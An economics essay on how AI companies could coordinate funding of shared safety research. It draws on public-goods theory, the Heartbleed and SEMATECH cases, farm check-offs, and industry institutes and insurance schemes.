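Companies willing to support a shared fund still have to decide when to pay. The order of payment matters because later donors respond to earlier gifts. Each company may also hold back in the hope that another will pay first. Even a donor with nobody to wait for has to judge whether its money will do more good this year or in five years.

### When the first donor gives little

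In 1994 the economist Hal Varian showed that donors who give one after another never raise more than donors who all decide at once, and may raise less. The earlier example of two foundations with unequal stakes shows why. The first dollar of research is worth $1.50 to the large foundation and $1.20 to the small one, and both values fall by 5 cents for each $1 million in the pool. If they decide at the same time, the large foundation pays $10 million and the small one pays nothing.

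Now suppose the large foundation announces its gift first and cannot add to it later. If it gives nothing, the small foundation will put in $4 million, as it would on its own. The large foundation then pays nothing for research it values at $5.6 million. If it paid for the whole $10 million pool instead, it would come out only $2.5 million ahead. So it gives nothing, the pool shrinks to $4 million, and the foundations' combined net benefit falls from $12 million to $6 million.

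If the small foundation goes first instead, it gives nothing and the large one still pays $10 million. A fundraiser in this model should therefore let the donor who cares least go first. Going first rather than second is also worth more to that donor: $9.1 million for the small foundation, compared with $3.1 million for the large one. Even when it moves first, the large foundation would pay for the pool if it expected less than about $1.7 million from the small one.

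All this assumes that the first donor cannot give again later. A large AI company would find that hard to prove, since everyone knows it could afford a second payment.

Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, tested Varian's theory on pairs of people in a laboratory. In one version of the game, pairs gave less in total when one member went first, as Varian predicted, but the split was less extreme than he predicted and going first brought no advantage. According to another version of the paper, with the same title, some second movers punished a small first gift by giving less than would have been best for themselves, which led first movers to give more. If a company opens a fund with a token payment, other companies may therefore give little too.

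### When the first donor gives a lot

In Varian's model, every extra dollar buys some extra research. But some projects are worth little until they are complete, and an early gift to one of these can encourage others to give. James Andreoni developed this theory of "seed money" in 1998.

In the earlier case of a $10 million project worth $6 million to each of two foundations, neither gives if it expects the other to give nothing. An early gift of $4.5 million from someone else leaves $5.5 million to raise, which either foundation would pay by itself. The outcome in which neither foundation gives is then no longer stable.

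List and Lucking-Reiley tested this in a real fundraising campaign for a new environmental policy centre at the University of Central Florida (*The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, 2002). They wrote to 3,000 households that earned more than $70,000 a year and had given to charity before. They randomly divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a separate $3,000 computer. The letters differed only in the amount already raised and whether donors would get a refund if their group missed its target.

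| Seed money | Still needed | Raised without refund offer | Raised with refund offer | Households that gave | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 (10%) | $2,700 | $202 | $379 | 3.7% | $16 |
| $1,000 (33%) | $2,000 | $805 | $863 | 6.4% | $26 |
| $2,000 (67%) | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 | 8.2% | $40 |

The two groups with the most seed money gave $3,260, 5.6 times the $581 from the two groups with the least, because more people gave and they gave larger amounts. Only those two groups reached their targets. Raising the seed money by $1,700 brought in about $1,340 more per group, or 79 cents for each extra dollar. The refund offer had a much smaller effect, raising total gifts by 21% across the three levels of seed money.

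Andreoni's theory may not be the whole explanation. Donors could have taken a large early gift as a sign that someone well informed had checked the project. An AI company with its own safety researchers would probably rely less on such a sign than a household deciding whether to give $40. The groups without a refund offer also knew that if the campaign missed its target, the centre would spend their money on something other than the computer, so their gifts would not be wasted.

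Seed money can also create a new problem. Once the early $4.5 million is in place, either foundation would be willing to pay the remaining $5.5 million, but each would prefer that the other pay it.

### How long each company waits

In what economists call a waiting game, each party would pay if it had to but prefers to wait for another to pay first. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and is worth $16 million to each of four companies. A company that pays for it alone gains $6 million, while one that gets it free gains $16 million.

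If the companies are identical and cannot agree on who should pay, each may choose at random when to pay. Let *d* be the discount rate, the rate at which a benefit loses value per year of delay. Let λ be the rate at which each company pays, so that it pays with probability λ*t* in a short period of *t* years.

A company that waits for this short period delays its own $6 million gain, which costs it 6*dt* million dollars. But there is a 3λ*t* chance that one of the other three pays in the meantime and saves it $10 million. The company is willing to leave its timing to chance only if the expected saving equals the cost of waiting:

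3λ × 10 = *d* × 6, so λ = 0.2*d*.

Since any of the four may pay, the rate at which someone pays is 4λ, or 0.8*d*. With *n* companies, a cost *c* and a benefit *v* to each, the general formula is

rate = *n*/(*n* − 1) × *d* × (*v* − *c*)/*c*,

which here is (4/3) × *d* × (16 − 10)/10. The expected delay is one divided by this rate. At a discount rate of 10% it is 12.5 years, and there is still a 14% chance that nobody has paid after 25 years. At a discount rate of 100% it is 1.25 years. A rate that high could make sense in AI if the companies expected the research to go out of date quickly, because the risk of obsolescence adds to the discount rate.

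The wait grows with the number of companies, because each has more rivals who might pay instead. At 10%, two companies would wait 8.3 years on average and ten would wait 15.

If one company paid at once, the four together would gain $54 million. In the waiting game, each can expect only $6 million, the same as if it had paid immediately, so the four together expect $24 million. This expected loss of $30 million is the same at any discount rate, because more impatient companies wait for less time but lose more from each year of waiting.

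### Who gives in

The waiting game also has equilibria without delay. If three of the four companies are certain never to pay, the fourth does best to pay at once, and the other three then have no reason to change. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) show in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* that any member of the group could be the one who pays in such an equilibrium, so the theory alone does not determine who pays.

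They found that a time limit on the research's usefulness determines who pays first. Suppose the research saves a company $1.6 million a year but will become useless in 20 years. At a 10% discount rate, paying $10 million is worthwhile only while at least 9.8 years of savings remain, so the company stops being willing to pay after about 10.2 years. A company that saves $2 million a year stays willing for about 13.1 years.

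Once the others have dropped out, the company with the largest savings pays because it knows that nobody else will. Shortly before that point, the others would rather wait for it to pay than pay themselves. It can foresee this, so it gains nothing by holding out then either. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date, so the company pays on the first day.

More generally, if the parties are otherwise alike, the one that pays is the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the most impatience or the longest time horizon. Bilodeau and Slivinski give the example of a university department, where professors close to retirement are less likely to volunteer as chair. The finding about benefit and cost resembles Olson's claim that the party with the largest stake carries the burden. But the overall result holds only if every company knows the others' benefits and costs and trusts them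 to follow a long chain of reasoning.

Companies usually do not know what a project would cost their rivals. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) studies a group whose members value a public good equally but have different private costs of providing it. As Bilodeau and Slivinski describe the result, members with higher costs wait longer, so the member with the lowest cost eventually reveals itself by paying first.

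Suppose each company's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $8 million and $12 million, and only the company knows its own figure. The benefit is still $16 million each and the discount rate 10%. A company with a cost of $8 million pays at once, but one with a cost of $9 million waits 9.9 years and one with a cost of $10 million waits about 28 years. On average, the first payment arrives after 9.3 years. The company with the lowest cost, perhaps one with idle computing power to lend, pays first, but the delay uses up much of the benefit.

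These delays are not forecasts, because the companies can talk to one another. Under a contract that takes effect only if all four sign, each could pay $2.5 million and gain $13.5 million. But negotiations can also cause delays if each company holds out to pay a smaller share.

### How rivalry changes the wait

Competition usually makes the wait longer. If it passes a quarter of the research benefit on to customers (a competed-away share *r* of 0.25), each company keeps $12 million instead of $16 million and gains only $2 million by paying alone. Each company then has less reason to end the wait, so the expected delay triples. Paying can also weaken a company against rivals that kept their money, which acts like an extra cost. Credit with regulators or recruits has the opposite effect, acting like a lower cost.

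| Situation | Benefit to each company | Net cost to the payer | Expected delay at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of rivalry | $16m | $10m | 12.5 years |
| *r* is 0.25 | $12m | $10m | 37.5 years |
| *r* is 0.375 | $10m | $10m | Nobody has a reason to pay |
| Paying sets a company back by a further $2m | $16m | $12m | 22.5 years |
| The payer alone gets credit worth $2m | $16m | $8m | 7.5 years |

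But rivalry can also eliminate the wait. In Bilodeau and Slivinski's model, people may care who does a job, but each would rather anyone else do it than do it themselves. Bilodeau and Slivinski note that if this preference is reversed, a professor might run for department chair just to keep a colleague out. They did not solve that version, which is no longer a waiting game.

Companies might race to fund a safety test if whichever pays for it also gets to design it. Suppose the test costs $10 million and is worth $16 million to the company that designs it, but only $5 million to its rival, because the designer will suit it to its own models. Each company would rather pay and come out $6 million ahead than let the other pay and gain $5 million. The public would get a test sooner, but the winner might make it easy to pass. An independent administrator would reduce that risk but also remove this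 reason to hurry.

### Paying in instalments

A company may be more willing to pay if it can give a little, see what the others do, and then give more. Suppose the four companies from the original example, each of which gets $0.40 from every dollar in the pool, plan to give $10 million each. Each gets another $1 million of benefit if the pool reaches the full $40 million by a deadline, perhaps because this completes a shared testing facility. If companies have to pay their full share in a single payment and the other three pay, a company nets $7 million by paying and $12 million by holding back, so it holds back.

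Now suppose each company pays $1 million a quarter for ten quarters, and everyone stops for good if anyone misses a payment. A company that skips a quarter saves $1 million and still gets $1.2 million from the others' payments that quarter, but then the payments end. In the last quarter, paying leaves it with $0.6 million plus the $1 million completion benefit, which is more than the $1.2 million it would get by skipping. It gains even more by paying in earlier quarters, because more of the project is still to come, so instalments make it worthwhile for every company to pay.

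The plan fails without the completion benefit. Each company would skip the last payment, because $1.2 million is more than $0.6 million. If nobody were going to make the last payment, nobody would have a reason to make the one before it, and so on back to the first.

In a model Anat Admati and Motty Perry published in 1991, two partners take turns contributing to a project that is worth nothing until it is finished, and neither can get its money back. Some projects that would benefit the pair never get finished, because the partners cannot commit to future payments. Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews reached a more hopeful result in 2000, finding that repeated giving can complete some projects that a single round cannot.

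Without commitment, each funder may delay the last payment in the hope that the other will make it. Suppose two foundations take turns each month, and the finished project is worth $6 million to each. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a month's delay costs each foundation about $50,000. If a foundation expects the other to finish the project next month, it will make the last payment now only if that payment is less than $50,000. A foundation that has already paid most of its share also can't threaten to withhold that money. Admati and Perry found better results when partners make promises first and pay only once the promises cover the full cost.

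John Duffy, Jack Ochs and Lise Vesterlund tested instalments in the laboratory in *Giving Little by Little* (2007). People gave more over several rounds than in a single round, as Marx and Matthews predicted. But the increase did not depend on a completion benefit, or on whether players could respond to what others in their group had done. Instalments may therefore help for a reason the theory leaves out, and the experiment gives little support to the idea that people keep paying for fear that others will stop.

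Marco Battaglini, Salvatore Nunnari and Thomas Palfrey ran a different experiment, in which groups built up a lasting public good over many rounds. Groups whose members could also take money back out ended up with less of the good than groups whose contributions were permanent, as the economists' theory predicted. A contributor has less reason to add money if others can withdraw it later. Both kinds of group built the good too slowly and ended up with too little, though they did better than the theory predicted.

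For a research fund, these results favour regular payments that contributors cannot reclaim once the work has begun. A multi-year pledge that a company can cancel at any time is closer to the version of the experiment in which members could withdraw money. Non-refundable payments expose a company to the risk that others will stop paying, but small instalments limit that risk. In the ten-quarter plan, if a rival breaks its promise, a company that has paid on time loses at most $1 million before it can stop too.

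### Whether money is worth more now or later

Even a sole donor may have reasons to delay. Money can earn interest, and research on future AI systems may be easier once those systems exist. The main argument for paying early is that some research must be finished before the systems it protects are in use.

Suppose a test for a new kind of AI system takes three years to develop and the first such system will go on sale in four. If a donor pays $10 million now, the test will be ready a year before the system. Investing the money at 5% for two years first would give the donor about $11 million, but the test would be a year late. Extra money doesn't always make up the time, because researchers need training and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A late test may still be useful for later systems, so how much the delay matters depends on how much harm the first system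 can do.

Waiting also brings information. Suppose there is an even chance that a change in how companies build AI will make a $10 million project useless. If the project remains useful, it is worth $16 million to each of the four companies. A company that pays for it now loses $2 million on average. Suppose also that waiting a year would reveal whether the project is useful, but would cut its benefit by a fifth, to $12.8 million per company. A company that waits and pays only if the project is useful gains $1.4 million on average, so a company acting alone would wait.

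The four companies together do better by paying now, which brings them an average gain of $22 million, than by waiting, which brings $20.6 million. When the benefit shrinks, the group loses more than a single company does, because all four share the benefit but the cost is the same $10 million. Free-riding can therefore look like sensible caution, since a company may honestly say that it wants to know more before it pays, even when delay is bad for the group.

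### Pledging before anyone knows who will lead

Companies may find it easier to agree to share costs before they know which of them will be ahead. In the $40 million pool described earlier, the technical leader gains $8 million, the company in last place gains $24 million and the other two gain $16 million each. If each pays $10 million, the leader loses $2 million overall and will refuse. But if each company thinks it is equally likely to end up in any of the four positions, it expects to gain $16 million on average and would sign. The agreement then has to be binding, because the company that turns out to be the leader will regret signing it.

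Bova and colleagues studied the same timing question for the windfall clause, a promise to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits from very powerful AI. They compared companies signing the clause early, before anyone knows who is ahead in the race to build such AI, with companies signing it late, once everyone's capabilities are public.

As in the earlier example, the clause requires the winner to give away 80% of the prize, companies value each donated dollar at 80 cents, and each company considers a rival's victory 80% as bad as a disaster. Suppose four companies have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, on a scale where making a system fully safe takes 1 unit. If they do not yet know their positions, the clause raises the average chance of avoiding disaster from 12.5% to about 48%. It also raises each company's expected payoff from 0.05 to 0.34, where the prize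 is worth 1.

In this example, every company would still want the clause after learning who was ahead. A leader would refuse only if its lead exceeded about 0.67, because it could then win fairly safely without giving anything away. No lead here can exceed 0.5. Bova and colleagues found more generally that companies rarely want to withdraw when they learn more, and that they would often accept a wider range of clauses once capabilities are public. Companies also gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous.

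The leader accepts the windfall clause but refuses to join the research fund because it gains less from the fund. In the race, a disaster destroys the prize for everyone, so the leader gains a lot when competition becomes less reckless. The fund only gives the leader research it has mostly done already. Early pledges therefore matter more for a research fund than for a windfall clause, unless the leader believes a rival's accident would badly damage its own business.

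### Money that arrives after a disaster

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. The flaw let attackers read data from a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys, and had been in released versions for about two years. Some of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL, yet the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations and had a tiny staff.

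Less than three weeks after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen technology companies backed it, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. Each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, totaling nearly $4 million. It soon paid for developers to work on OpenSSL and for an audit of its code, and supported other widely used projects.

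Several of the backers were direct competitors, but rivalry gave them little reason to refuse. They all used the same software, few customers chose a supplier because of it, and each backer promised a very small amount relative to its income. The backers probably lost only a small share of the benefit to competition with each other.

The waiting game does not explain the earlier neglect very well. Suppose that proper maintenance would have cost $1 million and been worth $20 million to each of twelve companies. At a discount rate of 10%, the formula gives an expected wait of only about six months, because the benefit is so much larger than the cost. More likely, the executives did not know how little money the project had, or assumed that someone was already looking after it. After Heartbleed, they knew the project had been neglected, and they would look careless if they didn't pay.

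Some AI safety research may be neglected because potential funders don't know it needs money, as was the case with OpenSSL. If so, a public list of important projects and their budgets might help more than a cleverly designed contract. But AI companies employ people to think about safety, so ignorance is a less convincing excuse for them than it was for OpenSSL's users.

Heartbleed also shows the limits of paying afterwards. Website owners could install a corrected version of OpenSSL within days, and the new money went towards preventing the next flaw. An AI disaster might not be so quick to repair, and research that takes several years cannot prevent a disaster if it starts afterwards. Heartbleed is also a favourable example, because people remember it partly for the fund that followed and more easily overlook accidents that led to no lasting funding.

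### Money that depends on share listings

Much of the private wealth that could fund AI safety research is held as shares in AI companies, which are often hard to sell until the company lists on a stock exchange. In September 2026, Stan reported Alexander Berger's projection of an extra $40 billion a year for American philanthropy, which depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Berger presented the figure as a modelled projection, not a commitment.

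Anthropic has since listed, which meets one of the two conditions. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after it raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was still planning to list in 2027, according to an Associated Press report that Boston 25 News published in October 2026.

A listing releases the money in stages. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the main restrictions on selling. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days, or until about mid-May 2027. The co-founders and anyone who owns more than 0.5% of the company may have to wait a year. Donors then have to choose where to give, and research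 groups have to hire, so much of the resulting research may not begin before 2028.

The amount is uncertain as well. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50. They closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A pledge of 100,000 shares to a research fund would have been worth $8.3 million at the offer price, $11.2 million at the opening and $9.7 million at the close. A pledge in dollars would make planning easier for the fund, but the donor would then bear the risk of a fall in the share price.

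Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if its shareholders approve. At the offer price, the company's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so the stake would be worth about $55 billion. American law requires a private foundation to distribute about 5% of its assets each year, or about $2.75 billion for a stake of this size. But Anthropic chose a limited-liability company, which has no such minimum. The company said the fund might address the effects of AI on jobs, for example, but had not settled how it would be run. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted in the Associated Press report, described the announcement as an intention rather than "an act now".

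Neither company needs to go public to fund a $10 million pool like the one announced in 2023. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, before it sold any shares to the public, and $10 million is less than a hundredth of 1% of that. If a company says it must wait for its listing before joining a pool of that size, the reason is probably not lack of money. The listing does matter for gifts from founders, employees and early investors.

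Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. The Heartbleed failure brought in new money because the companies that paid were still rich. If a serious AI accident caused AI shares to collapse, donors who held them would have less to give just as the need for research became obvious. A fund can reduce this risk by immediately selling donated shares and holding safer assets, but it then gives up any later rise in the share price.

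## Dues, levies and exclusive access as ways to stop free-riding

Pledges and seed money encourage companies to pay, but a company can still refuse and use the published results. A fund can prevent this by withholding its results from non-payers, or a government can require every company to contribute. An outsider can also add money or make refusal expensive. Other industries have tried all of these remedies, and their experience shows the drawbacks of each.

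### Keeping non-payers out

In 1987, 14 American chipmakers formed SEMATECH, a research consortium that worked on improving chip manufacturing but did not design or sell chips. Japanese competitors were taking their customers, and Congress had recently loosened antitrust rules for joint research. According to Tech Monitor, the board of the industry's trade association agreed to seek $125 million a year from members, provided that the federal government matched it. The budget settled at roughly $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid just under half.

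Each member of Sematech paid dues of 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). A company with chip sales of $50 million therefore paid 2% of them, while one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other small firms said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

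If SEMATECH helped a supplier develop a new machine, the supplier could sell it only to members for the first year. Members also had exclusive use of the consortium's inventions for two years, after which other American firms could license them cheaply. Foreign-owned companies could not join.

The one-year rule lasted only until late 1991. Non-members attacked it, and so did the equipment makers, who needed as many customers as possible to recover the cost of a new machine. Members kept the right to buy first, which gave them a head start of six to nine months. SEMATECH dropped the licensing rule too. A safety fund that paid startups to build testing tools could face the same complaint, since the startups would want to sell to every AI company.

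SEMATECH also shifted its spending toward projects with equipment makers, from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991. Better American machines would eventually help every chipmaker, so this spending was closer to a pure public good, but it gave members less of an advantage over outsiders. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that the consortium had strayed from developing advanced manufacturing processes and was handing cash to equipment companies.

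One advantage of SEMATECH membership, sending staff to work there, did not depend on secrecy. Member companies lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each, and executives told government auditors that SEMATECH's technology spread most easily from person to person. A safety fund could publish everything and still benefit contributors by reserving such placements for them, because their researchers would return knowing how to use the results.

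### What SEMATECH did to members' own research

Irwin and Klenow tried to measure how the consortium affected its members' total research spending. They considered two explanations for why companies joined. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, dues oblige members to pay for research that each would otherwise leave to others because the results leak to rivals. Total spending then rises by at most the $100 million a year that members paid in. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop duplicating one another's work, so they spend less and learn as much as before.

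The economists compared research spending as a share of sales at members and non-members, using data on 71 semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993. After allowing for each firm's usual level of spending, its age and industry-wide swings, they found that membership was associated with a fall in that share of between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points. Using 1.4 points, the middle of that range, they calculated that members would have spent $2.5 billion on research in 1991 without SEMATECH, instead of $2.2 billion, which suggests that the consortium cut its members' research spending by $300 million a year.

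Their model shows how little each member had to gain for this to happen. A member's effective research is

own research + 2θ*S*,

where *S* is the total of all members' dues and the 2 comes from the federal match. The usefulness parameter θ is the amount of a member's own research that a dollar of SEMATECH's spending replaces. If 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales, 2*S* equals 28% of one member's sales. Each member can then cut its own research by 28θ% of sales, and saves (28θ − 1)% after paying its dues. A saving of 1.4% requires a θ of only about 0.086. Each dollar that SEMATECH spent would have replaced less than 9 cents of research at any one company but $1.20 across all 14, and the members had put up only half of that dollar.

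Irwin and Klenow concluded that their results fit the sharing hypothesis better, and that sharing gives the government no reason to pay because companies already profit from avoiding duplication. Their small survey also fit this hypothesis better. Of the five companies that answered, three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending and two said it had let them spend less.

Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, challenged both the estimate and the conclusion. They obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. One reported fall of about 1 percentage point was about 0.01 points in their rerun, although a version that gave more weight to larger firms held up. They then added 46 firms and five more years of data. The main estimates ranged from a rise of 1.2 points to a fall of 6.5, depending on which firms they included and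 how they weighted them, with very wide margins of error. They thought the data suggested some reduction but put little trust in its estimated size.

Even a firm estimate would not show why spending changed. Companies that coordinate can choose to do less research when little of it spills over, as in the joint-venture models described earlier. Sharing work can also increase research. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of preliminary work before they can start a $30 million project of their own, and each project would earn $80 million. Neither would begin alone, because it would lose $10 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $60 million in total and gains $20 million, so combined research spending rises from zero to $120 million.

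The members' later behaviour is better evidence that they valued the work. SEMATECH's board voted in July 1994 to continue without federal money, according to the consortium's report *SEMATECH 1987–1997*. Flamm and Wang report that members paid in more after the subsidy ended in 1996 than they had before. The federal match may have helped to start the consortium, but members did not need it to continue. Their willingness to pay is weak evidence of how much the public gained.

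If AI companies cut their own safety budgets after joining a pool, the cut would be just as hard to interpret. When four companies no longer each build the same test, they free up money for other work. But duplication is probably worth more in safety research than in chipmaking, because a second team working separately may notice a danger that the first missed.

### A head start for those who pay

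Contributors can also get the results before everyone else. Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, took this approach in a project to collect data for AI models of the cell. In October 2026, Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs agreed to contribute a total of $300 million. The last two belong to Alphabet, so the money comes from two corporate groups.

The project is nominally worth $1.8 billion. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) shows that this includes $500 million Biohub had already committed and existing datasets on which the government had spent more than $500 million. The Department of Energy will add more than $500 million over five years.

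In KSL's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*, Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, said that commercial funders can work on the data during an embargo period before its public release, while the government-funded work has no embargo. The embargo lasts one year, according to an Axios report cited in Exame's *Zuckerberg atrai Google e governo dos EUA para megaprojeto de IA* (2026). When Biohub (2026) launched the project in April, it promised to make the data it generated open and free. The embargo delays public release of some of the data, but it brings in companies that might not have paid for something their competitors would receive on the same day. Rives said Biohub would approach pharmaceutical companies next.

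An embargo has to last longer if the results keep their value longer. In the four-company example with no competed-away share, an embargo makes paying the better choice only if it costs a lone free-rider more than half of the $12 million it would otherwise get. If the results stay equally useful for four years, the embargo must last more than two years. A one-year embargo works only if they stay useful for less than two years.

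The embargo therefore stops free-riding only by making the results much less useful to those who wait. If the public loses the same share, its benefit from a $40 million pool falls from $120 million to $60 million. That is still far better than no pool, and the companies' own gain of $24 million is unchanged. But if the pool would have filled without an embargo, adding one only reduces the public's benefit by $60 million.

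For safety knowledge, the loss could be larger or smaller than half. Contributors can use the results immediately, which gives some protection to their customers and to the people their systems might harm. But a company outside the pool may release several models during the embargo, and if it publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the model once the safety method is released. Companies that refuse to pay for safety research may also be the least careful, and excluding them as a penalty for free-riding leaves the public exposed to their mistakes.

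Delay also keeps outside researchers from checking the work. A flawed test for dangerous capabilities could reassure four large companies for a year before anyone else had a chance to find the flaw.

Some safety knowledge, such as a working method of getting past a model's safeguards, should stay private for a while. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. But that delay is meant to protect users, so the researchers normally warn every affected company, including those that paid nothing toward the research.

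### Making every seller pay

American farmers have long paid for shared research and advertising through levies known as check-offs. The buyer deducts a fixed amount from the price of each animal or bale and passes it to a board that spends it for the whole industry. If payment were voluntary, some farmers would free-ride.

Some of these programmes at first let producers reclaim the levy. Under a 1966 law, cotton growers paid $1 a bale but could ask for a refund. This protected growers who thought the programme useless, but growers who valued it could also claim refunds and lose almost nothing. In 1990 Congress allowed the industry to end refunds, and growers and importers approved the change in a vote the following year. The levy then also covered imported cotton. The beef levy of $1 a head, which began in 1986, was refundable until 1988, when about 79% voted to make it permanent in a vote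 of cattle producers. Even a producer who would have claimed a refund could sensibly vote this way, because he gained from a rule that made everyone pay.

When the payers compete, a levy on sales also has an advantage over a fixed contribution, because they may be able to pass part of it on to customers, who receive much of the benefit. When the competed-away share *r* is 0.5, each of the four companies loses $2 million on a fixed payment of $10 million. If they instead pay the same amounts through a small levy on every model answer they sell, they all face the same extra cost per answer and can raise their prices. They may then pass half of the levy on to customers, just as they pass on half of the benefit. In that case, each company bears $5 million of the cost, keeps $8 million of the benefit and gains $3 million.

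This works only if the levy covers every important competitor. If it doesn't cover a foreign company or a free downloadable model, the companies that pay cannot raise their prices without losing customers. Cotton growers had the same problem until the levy applied to imports. The calculation also assumes that customers value the research. If the levy funded tests for rare catastrophes, and those tests mostly benefited other people, companies might vote it down, and the government would have to impose it without their consent.

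Companies that object to a compulsory levy can also challenge it in court. A mushroom grower, United Foods, refused to pay for generic mushroom advertising, and in 2001 the US Supreme Court held that the levy violated the company's freedom of speech. In 2005 the Court upheld a levy for beef advertising because the government controlled the advertisements, which made them the government's own speech. Research raises the free-speech problem less directly than advertising does, but the rulings suggest that an American levy is legally safer if public officials have the final say over how the money is spent.

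Levies fixed in law also lose value to inflation. The federal beef levy is still $1 a head, which now buys roughly a third of what it did in 1986. The programme's defenders cite a study by the Cornell economist Harry Kaiser, who estimated that each dollar spent between 2006 and 2013 returned $11.20 to the industry. The beef board commissioned the study, and the estimate is an average across all the board's activities, not just research.

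### When electricity companies began to compete

The Electric Power Research Institute shows how much a pool can depend on its members not being rivals. American utilities founded it in 1972, after senators proposed taxing electricity to fund a federal research agency. The companies preferred to run a research programme themselves. Membership was formally voluntary, and dues depended mainly on a utility's size.

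For two decades, the utilities had little reason to free-ride. Most were monopolies in their own regions, so research that helped a utility in Ohio took no customers from one in Georgia, and the competed-away share was close to zero. State regulators usually let utilities recover the dues from customers through rates, so shareholders bore almost none of the cost.

Both conditions weakened in the 1990s, when Congress opened wholesale electricity to competition and several states prepared to let customers choose their supplier. Utilities could no longer count on passing every cost to their customers, and the research results might help a future competitor. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in 1996 that utilities' research spending had fallen by about a third in three years. The institute responded by letting members pay for only the programmes they wanted instead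 of the whole portfolio. This kept money coming in, but long-term work of general benefit became harder to fund because each utility could leave the others to pay for it.

California replaced the lost contributions with a mandatory charge. Its 1996 law on electricity competition required the large utilities to collect at least $62.5 million a year from customers for public-interest energy research. The utilities could no longer gain by cutting their share, because customers paid the charge through their bills and the state decided how to spend it.

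This is useful evidence on rivalry because the institute and the kind of research stayed the same while competition increased. But cost recovery changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall in spending was due to competition. AI companies are more like the utilities after the change than before it, since they compete for the same customers and no regulator guarantees that they can recover what they pay.

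### Money and pressure from outside

The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies how air pollution harms people. For decades the Environmental Protection Agency paid about half of the institute's core budget, and makers of vehicles and engines paid the other half in proportion to their sales. Each side contributed only roughly $5 million a year.

A federal law of 1977 had given the manufacturers a reason to pay by barring emission controls that created an unreasonable risk to health. They needed evidence about their exhaust emissions, but few people would have trusted studies funded only by the industry. Manufacturers would have been similarly suspicious of the agency's own studies. Because the two sides paid equally, each got results that the other would find hard to dismiss. The institute also kept its sponsors off its board and used separate committees to choose and review studies.

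The arrangement was seriously tested in the late 1990s. Two large American studies had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and the agency used them to justify stricter limits. Industry critics demanded the underlying data, which contained private medical information. The researchers gave the data to the Health Effects Institute, which confirmed the main findings in 2000. Many of the companies that had helped pay for the reanalysis did not welcome the result.

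A safety fund for AI could copy the separate committees and the fixed shares. An equal public share would also lower the companies' cost. In the four-company example, a dollar-for-dollar match turns $40 million from the companies into an $80 million pool, so the group breaks even at an *r* of 0.69 instead of 0.375. But a single company's dollar would still return only 80 cents to it, even with no competition. The match would not stop free-riding by itself, so the fund would also need a sales formula or a contract. The fund could also fail if either sponsor withdrew.

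The nuclear industry relies more on pressure than on money. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades the plants it evaluates, and chief executives learn one another's grades at private meetings. The industry's mutual insurer has required policyholders to belong to INPO and has used the grades to set premiums. Federal rules also require every operator to carry property insurance. An operator that left INPO would therefore have trouble with both its insurer and its regulator.

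Even so, peer pressure had limits, and utilities took INPO's threats seriously because the federal regulator could shut a plant. In the 1980s INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The regulator closed the plant in March 1987, after finding that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning assessment to the company's leadership, other utilities backed it, and the top executives soon left.

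Every American nuclear operator stayed in INPO while utilities were cutting their research contributions. Utilities that cut research lost only the research, whereas leaving INPO would have put their insurance and their standing with the regulator at risk. The drawback of INPO's approach is that the public cannot check whether its grades are deserved, because it keeps plant reports confidential so that operators will be frank with inspectors.

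### Insurance that pays for research

Trout proposes using compulsory insurance to similar effect in AI. Leading developers would have to insure against catastrophes, and lawmakers would design the mandate so that one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), covered them all. Developers could not meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that covers only the company that owns it.

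A single insurer for the whole industry would have a reason to fund shared research that no single developer has. Suppose each of four developers has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs its insurer $5 billion, and $40 million of research would cut each chance by a tenth, saving $5 million a year per developer. An insurer covering one developer would need eight years to recover the $40 million, by which time the method might be obsolete. An insurer covering all four would save $20 million a year and recover the money in two years. The industry-wide insurer could pay for the research out of premiums, so no developer could refuse its share without losing the insurance it needs to operate.

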